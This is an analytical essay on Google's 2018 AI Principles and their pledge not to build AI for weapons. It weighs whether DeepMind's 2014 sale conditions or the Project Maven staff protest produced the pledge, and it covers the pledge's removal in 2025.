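# Google's 2018 AI Principles, the 2025 removal of the weapons pledge, and DeepMind's influence

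## The pledge, its removal, and the question about DeepMind

Google's AI Principles are the rules the company has set for its own work on artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the first version on 7 June 2018. The 2018 pledge was its list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. The pledge followed a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Staff emails reported by The Intercept (2018) show that Google had signed on as a contractor by September 2017. By April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). On 1 June, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane,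 2018) reported that the company would let the contract lapse.

The pledge stood for a little over six and a half years. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a post on Google's blog, *Responsible AI*. The new principles omitted the list, and the post did not mention the dropped promises, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) observed. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI systems for classified military work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. The terms allow use for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026).

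Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. A New York Times article, *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018), described an acquisition agreement under which DeepMind's technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, says Hassabis sold the company on condition that something like the Pentagon contract would not happen, and that it is now happening. That may be a fair account of the promise about DeepMind's own technology, but it doesn't establish where Google's promise came from. The acquisition conditions covered what DeepMind made, whereas the 2018 pledge covered everything Google made, and a company can accept a restriction on one subsidiary without extending it to the rest.

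The answer matters to people who want to know whether a laboratory can sell itself to a large company and keep its limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because of the Pentagon contract. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes the laboratory as "an experiment in responsible corporate governance" that has now failed. How much the experiment achieved depends partly on whether DeepMind ever led Google to adopt a rule it would not otherwise have adopted.

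### People and dates

Google is an American search, advertising and cloud computing company owned by Alphabet, and Pichai runs both. Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg. He led it, and then the larger unit Google DeepMind, until 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change of leadership in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He is now the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Suleyman left long ago and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI; Herrera (2026) interviewed him in that role in *Microsoft AI chief*. Jeff Dean, an engineer who spent 27 years at Google and became its chief scientist, was never part of the original DeepMind. Google announced his departure on 5 August 2026 as well.

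| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, on terms that reportedly rule out military use of its technology |
| September 2017 | Google staff discuss the newly signed Project Maven contract by email |
| April 2018 | More than 3,100 employees sign a letter against Google's part in Maven |
| 1 June 2018 | The New York Times reports that Google will not renew the Maven contract |
| 7 June 2018 | Pichai publishes the AI Principles, with the 2018 pledge |
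| 18 July 2018 | DeepMind, its three founders and Dean sign a public statement against lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2021 | Google and Amazon win Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind |
| 4 February 2025 | Hassabis and Manyika announce new principles without the pledge |
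| 27 April 2026 | Google signs the agreement on classified work with the Pentagon |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the running of Google DeepMind |
| October 2026 | Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigns over the company's military contracts |

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) gives the background to the last entry. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus as well as to the Pentagon agreement.

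The statement of July 2018 is easily confused with Google's pledge. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised it. The signatories promised not to develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, or help anyone else do so. They used the term for weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Next Web (2018) lists all three DeepMind founders as signatories, and World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) adds Dean. The statement came nearly six weeks after the AI Principles, so it cannot have caused them, but it is good evidence of what the signatories believed that summer. Dean's signature also shows that hostility to such weapons reached the top of Google's research ranks outside DeepMind, which matters for deciding whose views Pichai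 was answering.

### What Google promised in 2018

*AI at Google: our principles*, posted on 7 June, begins with seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, uphold scientific standards, and be made available for uses consistent with the other objectives. Under the last objective, Google listed factors it would consider when judging a likely use, including whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer, or developing a custom product. This distinction matters for a cloud company because it can sell the same software to banks and armies.

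The four refusals come next, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

The first item covers technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Google immediately qualified it, saying that where there is a material risk of harm, it would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints. Google itself therefore judges whether the benefits are large enough. The item also adds little to the objective about benefiting society, under which Google had already said it would proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks, so a project that failed one test would generally fail the other.

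In the weapons item, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for certain "weapons or other technologies". The pledge made no exception for allied governments, self-defence or uses with large expected benefits. In later disputes, such a use is called a red line, meaning one that a company says it will refuse whatever the expected benefit.

The scope of Google's flat refusal depends on whether the phrase "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" limits "weapons" or only "other technologies". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, took "principal purpose" to limit both, so that Google would avoid only weapons made chiefly to injure, and complained that nobody could tell which weapons those were. On that reading, a system for shooting down incoming missiles might be acceptable, since its main purpose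 is to destroy missiles. The grammar also allows a stricter reading, in which Google refused all weapons and the phrase limits only the "other technologies". Pichai's statement a few lines later that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" favours the stricter reading.

"Directly facilitate" is harder to interpret, as Project Maven shows. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target, and Shane and Wakabayashi wrote that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Whether that counts as direct facilitation depends on how many human decisions may come between the software and the strike. Google gave no number and no example, so the pledge, on its wording alone, does not clearly forbid Maven, even though it followed the Maven dispute.

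Google's pledge on surveillance was narrower than the headlines suggested. It covers technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", so it does not rule out surveillance within those norms. Google did not identify the norms, and Kelleher pointed out that the United States was then rewriting many of them. This is a problem for the pledge because its scope depends on what states accept. If enough governments come to accept a kind of monitoring, the pledge no longer excludes it, even if Google leaves the wording unchanged.

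The remaining item rules out technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Because the test is the technology's purpose, the item does not clearly cover a product built for a lawful purpose that a customer then uses for an unlawful one.

Only the weapons item would stop Google from selling an ordinary, lawful weapon to a democratic government. Such a sale need not involve surveillance or break any law, and Google could decide that its benefits outweigh its risks. The other refusals depend on a cost-benefit judgement or a standard that somebody else sets, so a company that meant to obey the law and avoid net harm would have given up rather little by signing them. The weapons item most needs explaining because it ruled out business that Google could otherwise lawfully have taken. It and the surveillance item disappeared in 2025, while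 versions of the other two survived in the new text.

The pledge still allowed other military work. Directly after the list, Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", and named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that Google would actively look for more such work. The pledge covered all of Google's AI, while the acquisition conditions covered only DeepMind's technology. However, its ban on weapons was narrower than the conditions, which reportedly ruled out military use of any kind.

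The two also differ in how they could end. An agreement between buyer and seller has two parties, at least when they sign it, whereas Google made the pledge alone. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions, but he named no outside body to enforce them and set no procedure for changing them. He also promised a willingness to adapt as the company learned. A later edition, Google's *AI Principles*, repeats the four refusals from the June post and adds that "this list may evolve".

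### What it would mean for DeepMind to have caused the pledge

The causal question is whether Google would have published a company-wide refusal to build AI for weapons in 2018 if it had never owned DeepMind. In this counterfactual, Google would still have built up its own AI researchers at Google Brain, joined Project Maven, and faced a protest from its staff.

If Google would not have made the pledge without DeepMind, DeepMind was a necessary cause. If Google would have made a weaker or later pledge, DeepMind was a contributing cause. Under a weaker pledge, Google might have judged each weapons contract on its merits, as under the item on overall harm, instead of refusing them all. If the same list would have appeared in the same month without DeepMind, DeepMind was not a cause of it, however much its founders welcomed the result.

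The outcome needs to be defined before looking for its causes, because the definition determines which causes were necessary. If the outcome is just "some statement of AI ethics from Google", almost nothing in particular was necessary, since a large company under public pressure can arrive at one in many ways. Everyone who touched the draft becomes necessary if the outcome is the precise wording of 7 June. A useful definition between these two is a flat refusal of weapons work across the company, with its timing and strength allowed to vary.

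A harder problem arises when two causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose that either of two smoke detectors can set off a sprinkler, and that both detect a fire and the water comes on. The water would still have come on if either detector had been missing. Neither detector, considered separately, was therefore a necessary cause, and somebody who stopped there would conclude that neither had anything to do with the water.

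Something similar may have happened at Google. Suppose the staff revolt and the objections from DeepMind's leaders would each have been enough to produce the pledge. Then neither was necessary, and each makes the other's influence harder to detect. An employee could be right that Google would have given in to the petition regardless, but that wouldn't show that DeepMind did nothing. A memo from Hassabis urging a ban on weapons work would show that DeepMind pushed for one, but not that the push made a difference. It is also possible that the petition led Pichai to settle the matter first, so that an objection from DeepMind that would have been enough a month later had no effect.

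No one can rerun 2018 without DeepMind, but researchers can separate these cases using other evidence, such as who drafted the principles and who spoke to Pichai, the order of events, how closely the pledge resembles earlier texts, and how AI companies that faced similar pressure but had no equivalent of DeepMind behaved.

### Three explanations and three channels

One explanation for the pledge is that it grew out of the conditions of the DeepMind acquisition. Google had agreed in 2014 that some of its most valuable AI would not be used by militaries, and the pledge extended a form of that restriction to the rest of the company. Another explanation is that Google was responding to staff protest. Thousands of employees objected to Maven, Google gave up the contract, and the principles appeared within a week of that news.

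The third explanation is that Google was protecting its reputation, or writing down what was already company policy. In an email quoted by Fortune (2018), Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". As for existing policy, The Intercept noted that a company spokesperson told reporters a week before publication that principles already "under development" ruled out the use of AI in weaponry. A company may announce a policy to protect its image whether the policy is old or new.

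These explanations differ on which force was decisive, but they overlap. The Times article reported that DeepMind employees had protested against the Maven contract, so the staff revolt would have been somewhat smaller if Google had not owned DeepMind. Concern for reputation also overlaps with the revolt, since a petition with thousands of signatures attracts press coverage. Given this overlap, it helps to consider the three channels through which DeepMind could have influenced Google.

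The acquisition agreement is the most formal of them. It could oblige Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of Maven, but on the reported terms it could not stop Google Cloud from selling the Pentagon technology built elsewhere in the company. It could lead to a company-wide pledge only if somebody at Google decided that one rule for all its AI was better than a special rule for DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders could also use their standing with Pichai and his colleagues. According to the same Times article, they said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, and the heads of a prized laboratory can argue, embarrass or threaten to leave. Their influence could extend to all of Google's business. It would also leave the least trace, because a private conversation with a chief executive produces no public document.

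DeepMind's staff were the remaining channel of influence. Researchers whom rival companies would gladly hire have leverage that does not depend on a contract or on their managers. In 2018, however, they used it alongside thousands of other Google employees, so their effect on the outcome is hard to isolate.

These channels of influence may not last equally long. A contractual term holds only while the parties keep it in force and someone is willing to insist on it. Personal standing depends on the person. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that when a senior vice president replaced a chief executive in August 2026, some DeepMind employees saw the change as a further loss of the unit's influence. Staff leverage depends on how many people will act together and how badly the company needs them. DeepMind could therefore have had a real effect on the pledge in 2018 and been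 unable, or unwilling, to save it in 2025. The removal is evidence about DeepMind's influence in 2025, but it bears only weakly on what happened in 2018.

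## The case that DeepMind's sale conditions shaped the pledge

Google accepted a military ban for its best-known AI laboratory four years before it adopted a weapons ban for the whole company, and the case for DeepMind's influence rests on that order of events. When Pichai had to decide in the spring of 2018 what Google's AI should never do, the company had already seen how a ban worked in practice. DeepMind had become famous despite its ban. In 2016 its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, beat a human champion before an audience that Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), put at 280 million. The laboratory had also attracted hundreds of the field's most talented people, according to Hodson. DeepMind's example could have reassured an executive who would otherwise have thought a ban on military work eccentric or ruinous.

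On this view, the staff protest of 2018 forced Google to adopt some rule, and DeepMind's terms help explain why that rule included a flat refusal to build AI for weapons. The strength of the argument depends on what Google agreed to in 2014 and whether anyone brought those terms from DeepMind in London to the rest of the company.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

Neither company has published the contract, so any reconstruction of its terms relies on people who negotiated it or heard about it.

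Hassabis is the best witness to the sale conditions because he spent much of 2013 negotiating them, according to Hodson. In an interview that Turner quotes, he gave the condition as "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". But a founder who has sold a company has a reason to describe the terms favorably, and his one-sentence summary leaves out the definitions, any exceptions, and whatever might end the promise.

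The New York Times article of 30 May 2018, *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, is nearly as useful, because its reporters attributed the ban to the acquisition agreement. They did not say in that passage whether they had read the agreement or been told about it. Seven years later, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) still reported the promise as fact, stating in the introduction to an interview with Hassabis that he had "extracted a pledge" from Google that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes.

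The three accounts agree that Google ruled out military use, but Hassabis also mentioned intelligence, the Times surveillance, and TIME weapons. A police force that uses face-recognition software is carrying out surveillance but not military or intelligence work. An intelligence agency that uses AI to translate foreign newspapers is doing intelligence work without watching anyone in particular. The difference doesn't matter for Project Maven, because analysing drone footage for the Pentagon is military work in all three accounts. It matters more for customers such as police forces and border agencies, where nobody outside the two companies can tell what the contract allowed.

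What counted as technology "coming out of" DeepMind is just as unclear. A finished program written in London plainly qualifies, but a method that DeepMind published in a journal and an engineer in California then used is harder to classify. Hodson mentions that DeepMind wrote algorithms for cooling Google's data centres. If Google rented computers there to an air force, DeepMind's work would in a small way serve a military customer. Presumably nobody negotiating in 2013 meant to forbid that, but the published wording leaves unclear whether it was forbidden.

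The deal also included an ethics board, which the technology news site The Information reported in January 2014, the month of the sale. Hodson gave a much fuller account in 1843 magazine five years later. In the year before the acquisition, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. If DeepMind ever built the core technology for AGI, control of it would go to a panel called the Ethics Board rather than to Google as DeepMind's owner.

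Hodson relied on one person familiar with the transaction for the agreement's existence and contents. The same person said the board was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Someone else, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. Hodson spoke to 25 people for the article, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis declined to be interviewed. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the start. It did not deny the story, which lends the story some support, but a company that refuses to discuss its contracts might well have given the same reply if the story were only half right.

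Hodson's account of the Review Agreement does not mention military customers. This is no reason to doubt the military ban, since it could easily have been in a different document, but it does limit what the Review Agreement can explain. The agreement settled who would control AGI, which did not exist in 2018. The board would have had no claim on Maven's software even if DeepMind had written it, because a program for recognising vehicles in drone footage is a long way from AGI. Of the acquisition conditions, only the military ban deals with the same subject as the 2018 pledge. The Review Agreement supports the case less directly, because it indicates that Google was once willing to accept limits on what it could do with a company it had bought for $600 million.

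No public account identifies who could have enforced the sale conditions. After the sale, Alphabet was DeepMind's only shareholder. If only DeepMind had the right to enforce the ban, Alphabet controlled both parties to the agreement and could in effect release itself. If the founders, as sellers, also had that right, they could have gone to court. This would have given them much more bargaining power in 2018, at least in a dispute over DeepMind's own technology.

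### How a rule for one laboratory could have spread

The simplest way the sale conditions could have shaped the pledge is that DeepMind's technology was difficult to keep separate from the rest of Google's. A ban on the military use of one laboratory's work is easy to honour while the work stays in the laboratory, but by 2017 other Alphabet companies were using DeepMind's. According to Hodson, DeepMind billed them £54 million that year for services such as the cooling algorithms. Suppose Google Cloud sells an image-recognition service that engineers at Google Brain built with a training method from DeepMind, and an air force wants to buy it. Somebody has to decide whether the service contains DeepMind's technology, and decide again whenever the engineers change the software. An executive might prefer that Google refuse to sell any AI for military use, because then nobody would have to trace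 DeepMind's technology.

That reason fits the ban Google adopted rather badly, though it would be a sensible one for a company-wide ban. Google could still do other military work, so it would still have had to check whether, for example, a recruitment tool for the army contained anything from DeepMind. The pledge made that check unnecessary only for weapons and some surveillance. If Google's motive had been to comply with the 2014 terms, one would expect a broader ban, or at least some sign that a lawyer had raised the problem.

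The conditions more plausibly shaped the pledge by changing the argument inside Google. Before 2014 a manager could have told employees that a large technology company cannot refuse the military and stay in business. After the sale that claim was hard to defend, because Google had already refused on DeepMind's behalf. Researchers at Google Brain could reasonably ask why their colleagues in London had a protection that they lacked. The Times made the comparison public eight days before Pichai published the principles. If he had then announced that Google would judge weapons contracts case by case, he would have had to defend keeping DeepMind's AI from the Pentagon while being willing to sell it AI from the rest of the company.

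This is the best version of the case because it requires only that people knew about the contract and found it awkward, not that the contract bound anyone outside DeepMind. However, no public document records anyone raising the comparison with Pichai.

### DeepMind in the dispute over Maven

The Times reported that DeepMind's executives opposed military work and that its employees had protested against Maven. The reporters did not name the executives in that passage, explain whether the objection had reached Pichai, or say how many employees had protested.

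Even so, this is the most telling evidence on DeepMind's side. The article appeared before the principles did, so the opposition it describes could have influenced them. DeepMind employees were also protesting a contract held by Google Cloud, even though the reported terms already kept their own work from the Pentagon. This suggests that at least some of them wanted the restriction to reach further than the founders had negotiated.

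Hodson describes several sources of power that Hassabis held over Google. Many DeepMind employees felt more loyal to him than to the parent company, and Google preferred to have them work for it indirectly than to lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's results also brought Google good publicity when critics were accusing it of invading privacy and spreading false news. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then chief executive of Alphabet, was sympathetic to Hassabis and was the closest thing he had to a boss. Page outranked Pichai, so Pichai was not the only person Hassabis could appeal to.

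But DeepMind also needed Google. It lost £282 million in 2017, and Google's money kept the research going. The founders had personal reasons for caution too. In early 2019, Hodson wrote, they were only approaching the point at which they could leave with everything the sale had earned them, and Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. A founder who resigned over Maven in May 2018 might have given up a fortune and the computing power for his life's work. A threat to resign would therefore have been impressive but unlikely, and no source reports that any of the founders made one.

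Suleyman's role is better documented. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he recalled spending a huge amount of his time at DeepMind trying to bring outside oversight to how the company built its technology. One result was an ethics board for Google as a whole, distinct from the secret Ethics Board of the Review Agreement. It had nine independent members, who had no legal power to block a technology and could examine only what the company chose to show them. Suleyman said setting it up had taken two years. Google announced the board in the spring of 2019, so the work must have begun around the time Google was entering Project Maven and continued while colleagues drafted the AI Principles.

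Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, was therefore working on AI governance across Google while the principles were being drafted. This is stronger evidence than any on record about Hassabis, whose opposition the Times did not separate from that of DeepMind's other executives. Suleyman's role makes it quite likely that he knew about the drafting and fairly likely that somebody asked for his opinion, but it does not show that he was one of the drafters. Even if he favoured a board to advise on difficult cases, he might have been lukewarm about a list of things the company would never do.

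The same article complicates the case for giving DeepMind the main credit. One of the researchers the Times described as uneasy about military work was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who helped to oversee Google Brain's Toronto laboratory and had been open about his reluctance to work for the US government. His objection was decades old and owed nothing to DeepMind. He left the United States in the 1980s because he disapproved of military funding for AI, as Turner recalls in a longer 2026 essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Even without DeepMind, Pichai would still have had a celebrated scientist on his staff in 2018 with a long record of refusing military money.

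### The pledge on lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018, DeepMind, its founders and Dean signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which committed them to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind* names two more signatories from the research side: Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work.

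The July statement goes further than Google's pledge because it covers trade and support as well as design and deployment, and individuals who sign it remain committed when they change employers. But it is also much narrower, because it concerns only autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover a drone whose operator studies AI-labelled footage and then decides to fire. It probably doesn't cover Maven either, so an engineer could have signed it in good conscience while working on the Pentagon's drone software.

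This limits the statement's value as evidence about the spring. It confirms that the founders sincerely opposed one class of weapon and were willing to say so publicly, but it does not show whether they pressed Pichai to refuse all weapons. Signing also required little sacrifice by then, because Google had just publicly ruled out weapons AI and DeepMind was reportedly already under a military ban. The same signatures in April, with the Maven contract still running and Pichai undecided, would have been much stronger evidence of influence. Yagnik's name, like Dean's, also shows that the position was not DeepMind's alone.

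### The objection from Google Cloud

Google signed the Maven contract by September 2017, when the acquisition conditions were more than three and a half years old. If the conditions had enough moral force inside Google to shape the pledge, it is odd that they did not prevent the contract that started the controversy.

The legal answer is that Google Cloud broke no promise as long as its engineers built the drone software without anything from DeepMind. But anyone who gives this answer concedes most of the objection, because it means that for three and a half years Google treated the ban as a special term for one subsidiary and sold AI to the Pentagon as though the ban didn't apply to the rest of the company.

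The evidence that least fits this case comes from Diane Greene, who then ran Google Cloud. Fortune (2018), citing the news site Defense One, described a meeting she held for employees in April 2018. Greene told them that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology, and promised to take on no more work like Maven until they were in place. According to Defense One's sources, she was sorry that the company had signed the Maven contract without such guidelines. The division that dealt with the Pentagon therefore had no rule to consult in 2017, and Google had not turned anything it learned from buying DeepMind into written guidance for the people selling its AI. They may even have been seeking more military work, since an unnamed defence official told Defense One that Maven was a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work for Google at the Pentagon.

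Those who think DeepMind influenced the pledge can reply that a precedent may go unused until somebody needs it. Suppose a small law practice joins a large firm on condition that its own lawyers never act for tobacco companies. The rest of the firm takes tobacco clients for years, until one of those cases causes a scandal and the partners ban tobacco work throughout the firm. The scandal explains the timing of the ban, but the small practice's condition may explain why the partners chose a ban over a committee to review each client. In the same way, Maven could account for the timing of Google's pledge and DeepMind's sale conditions for part of its content.

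The reply is fair, and it supports the claim that DeepMind was a contributing cause. But accepting it means giving up the larger claim, because it implies that the conditions would have had no effect without the scandal. Even the smaller claim is hard to reconcile with the pledge's text. If anyone at Google used the 2014 terms as a model, they left out the broadest feature, the refusal of military work in general. Someone trying to calm employees angry about drones could also have come up with a weapons ban without any model.

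Turner had good reason to think well of DeepMind's founding promise, since he left partly because the company failed to keep it. Yet *Why I left Google DeepMind* treats the promise and the 2018 principles as separate matters. He writes that the founders sold on a promise about weapons, while the principles "were imposed by employee pressure". He says this only in passing and offers no evidence, but he had just spent months trying to get senior people at Google to act on their own commitments.

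## The case that the staff revolt produced the pledge

Turner did not say why he thought employee pressure had imposed the 2018 principles on Google, but the dates are good evidence for his view. News of Project Maven spread through the company in late February 2018, and Pichai published the principles about fourteen weeks later, on 7 June. In that time Google's leaders went from defending the contract to giving it up and promising not to build AI for weapons.

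### From the contract to the principles

The Defense Department set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the first goal was software that could detect objects in up to 38 categories. The department could also use it to follow individuals as they came and went. Sources told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that the algorithms labelled objects but did not select targets or order strikes.

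Google described its contribution as open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified images, which human analysts would review. But The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), citing an internal timeline of the project, reports closer involvement. A Google Cloud team visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software, and engineers worked continually with the military to improve it, including its user interface.

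The contract's value became part of the dispute. Greene told staff that it was "only" $9 million. But in a September 2017 email reported by The Intercept, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that she expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She also linked Maven to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on terms that prevented either company from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

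Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Word spread on an internal mailing list at the end of that month, and Conger and Cameron published the story in early March. Also early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military work. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, told the engineers it would be postponed. Current and former employees told Bloomberg News that the refusal had helped set off the larger protests.

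The petition became public on 4 April with more than 3,100 signatures, about five weeks after the news had spread internally, according to The Washington Times (2018). It demanded that Pichai cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints both demands in full.

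On 14 May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven and that nearly 4,000 had now signed. (Kelleher wrote of "dozens" of resignations, but the lower number is safer because Gizmodo had spoken to several of the people leaving.) Those resigning complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. Managers had promised an ethics policy within weeks, but staff were still waiting for it.

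On the same day, more than 90 academics published a letter supporting the employees, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The academics asked Google to end its work on Maven, develop no military technologies and support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June the letter had 1,179 signatures, according to ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

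Google backed down eighteen days after the resignations became news. On Friday 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reproduces part of Gizmodo's report of the meeting, which drew on accounts from three people. According to them, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that its new principles would come out the following week. Pichai published the principles on 7 June.

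Greene's remark is the best piece of evidence for this view. She ran the division that had won the contract, had defended the contract for three months, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' power to an audience that included some of them. But she was explaining why Google had dropped the contract, and her reported words don't explain why it went on to renounce weapons altogether. By "backlash" she could have meant bad press as well as angry staff.

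### How a small minority moved the company

The roughly 4,000 employees who signed were a small part of Google. Bloomberg News put them at about 5 per cent of full-time staff, and *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again* (Carpenter, 2021) put them at about 4 per cent of the workforce. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained to an audience in 2021 that veterans and members of veterans' families at Google outnumbered the protesters. He thought the protesters had caught management "flat-footed". Brown was making the Pentagon's case, but he was right that the petition did not show what most employees wanted. If the protest worked, it was because of what the signers could do to the company.

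The employees had leverage partly because they could leave. In 2018 a good machine-learning engineer was hard to replace and could find a similarly paid job elsewhere, so a resignation hurt Google more than it hurt the engineer. The petitioners warned Pichai that Maven would damage the company's "ability to compete for talent". One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend in good faith that anyone join Google. That gave the company reason to worry, because it recruited through its employees' friends and former classmates. A dozen resignations do little harm to a firm of Google's size, but its managers could not know how many more would follow.

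The engineers' scarce skills cannot fully explain their influence. Bloomberg News noted that the air gap was not especially difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. The nine who refused still won at least a delay or a smaller version of the feature, depending on which of Bloomberg's sources is right. They had standing among their colleagues, who treated them as heroes, and Hölzle may have been more worried about a wider revolt than about who would write the code.

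The protesters also embarrassed Google in public. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers leaked information about Maven to journalists, then signed the open letter against it once stories had appeared. The letter gave the journalists another story. Greene's conduct suggests how much the publicity mattered. On 8 June, the day after the principles came out, she admitted to staff that the $9 million figure had been wrong. In an email seen by Bloomberg News, she wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

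The contract was also small enough for Google to give up, at $15 million over 18 months. The work that Black hoped would follow was substantial, but losing it was a smaller sacrifice than her email implies. Google lacked the security certification for classified data that Amazon and Microsoft already had, so it was unlikely to win much of JEDI, and it dropped out of the bidding that October. Google also kept some ties to Maven. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. The same petition might well have failed if Maven had already been bringing in $250 million a year.

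### Research on the leverage of AI workers

Two academic studies treat the Maven protest as one in a longer series. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviews activism by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019, on autonomous weapons, on AI ethics and safety, and inside companies. It compares the cases with two bodies of theory, one about how networks of experts persuade governments and the other about how workers bargain with employers.

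In the bargaining theory, a side's power depends on how much it can hurt its opponent by refusing a deal and how well it can bear its own losses. Belfield judged that four of the theory's five factors favoured AI workers. Their products needed constant upkeep and often served consumers, who can take offence; their employers could not easily replace them; demand for their skills exceeded supply; and they were fairly committed to acting together. The fifth, the structure of bargaining, went against them because few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield concluded that the activists' success so far had "hinged on" a shared culture and high bargaining power. The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who evidently believed in this kind of leverage too. He advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few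 of them to meet demand.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) cites Maven as a case in which protest made managers worry about their legitimacy and so led them to write down ethical rules. The paper draws on an archive of more than 300 worker actions in the technology industry from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of those were protests against particular corporate contracts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news databases for terms such as "petition" and "strike" close to terms such as "employee", and added cases from organisers, reporters and the public. They counted an action only if at least two workers took part and pressed their cause beyond their own group.

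Neither study can show that leverage decided the outcome at Google. Belfield explains why such a protest could succeed, but does not compare it with similar protests by workers who were easier to replace, and interviewed activists and diplomats rather than Google's managers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan could find only protests that reached the press, mostly the English-language press, so their archive would miss a petition that a manager quietly ignored. Their list does include an open letter that failed. Microsoft employees published it in October 2018 to ask their company not to bid for JEDI, but Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract, which the Pentagon later scrapped. An open letter from engineers is therefore not enough by itself, and the argument that leverage decided the outcome at Google rests more on the sequence of events and on Greene's explanation than on either study.

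### What should happen when leverage falls

If staff won the pledge by threatening to harm the company, the pledge should weaken once they can no longer do so. Google made the pledge unilaterally, so only the prospect of another revolt held the company to it.

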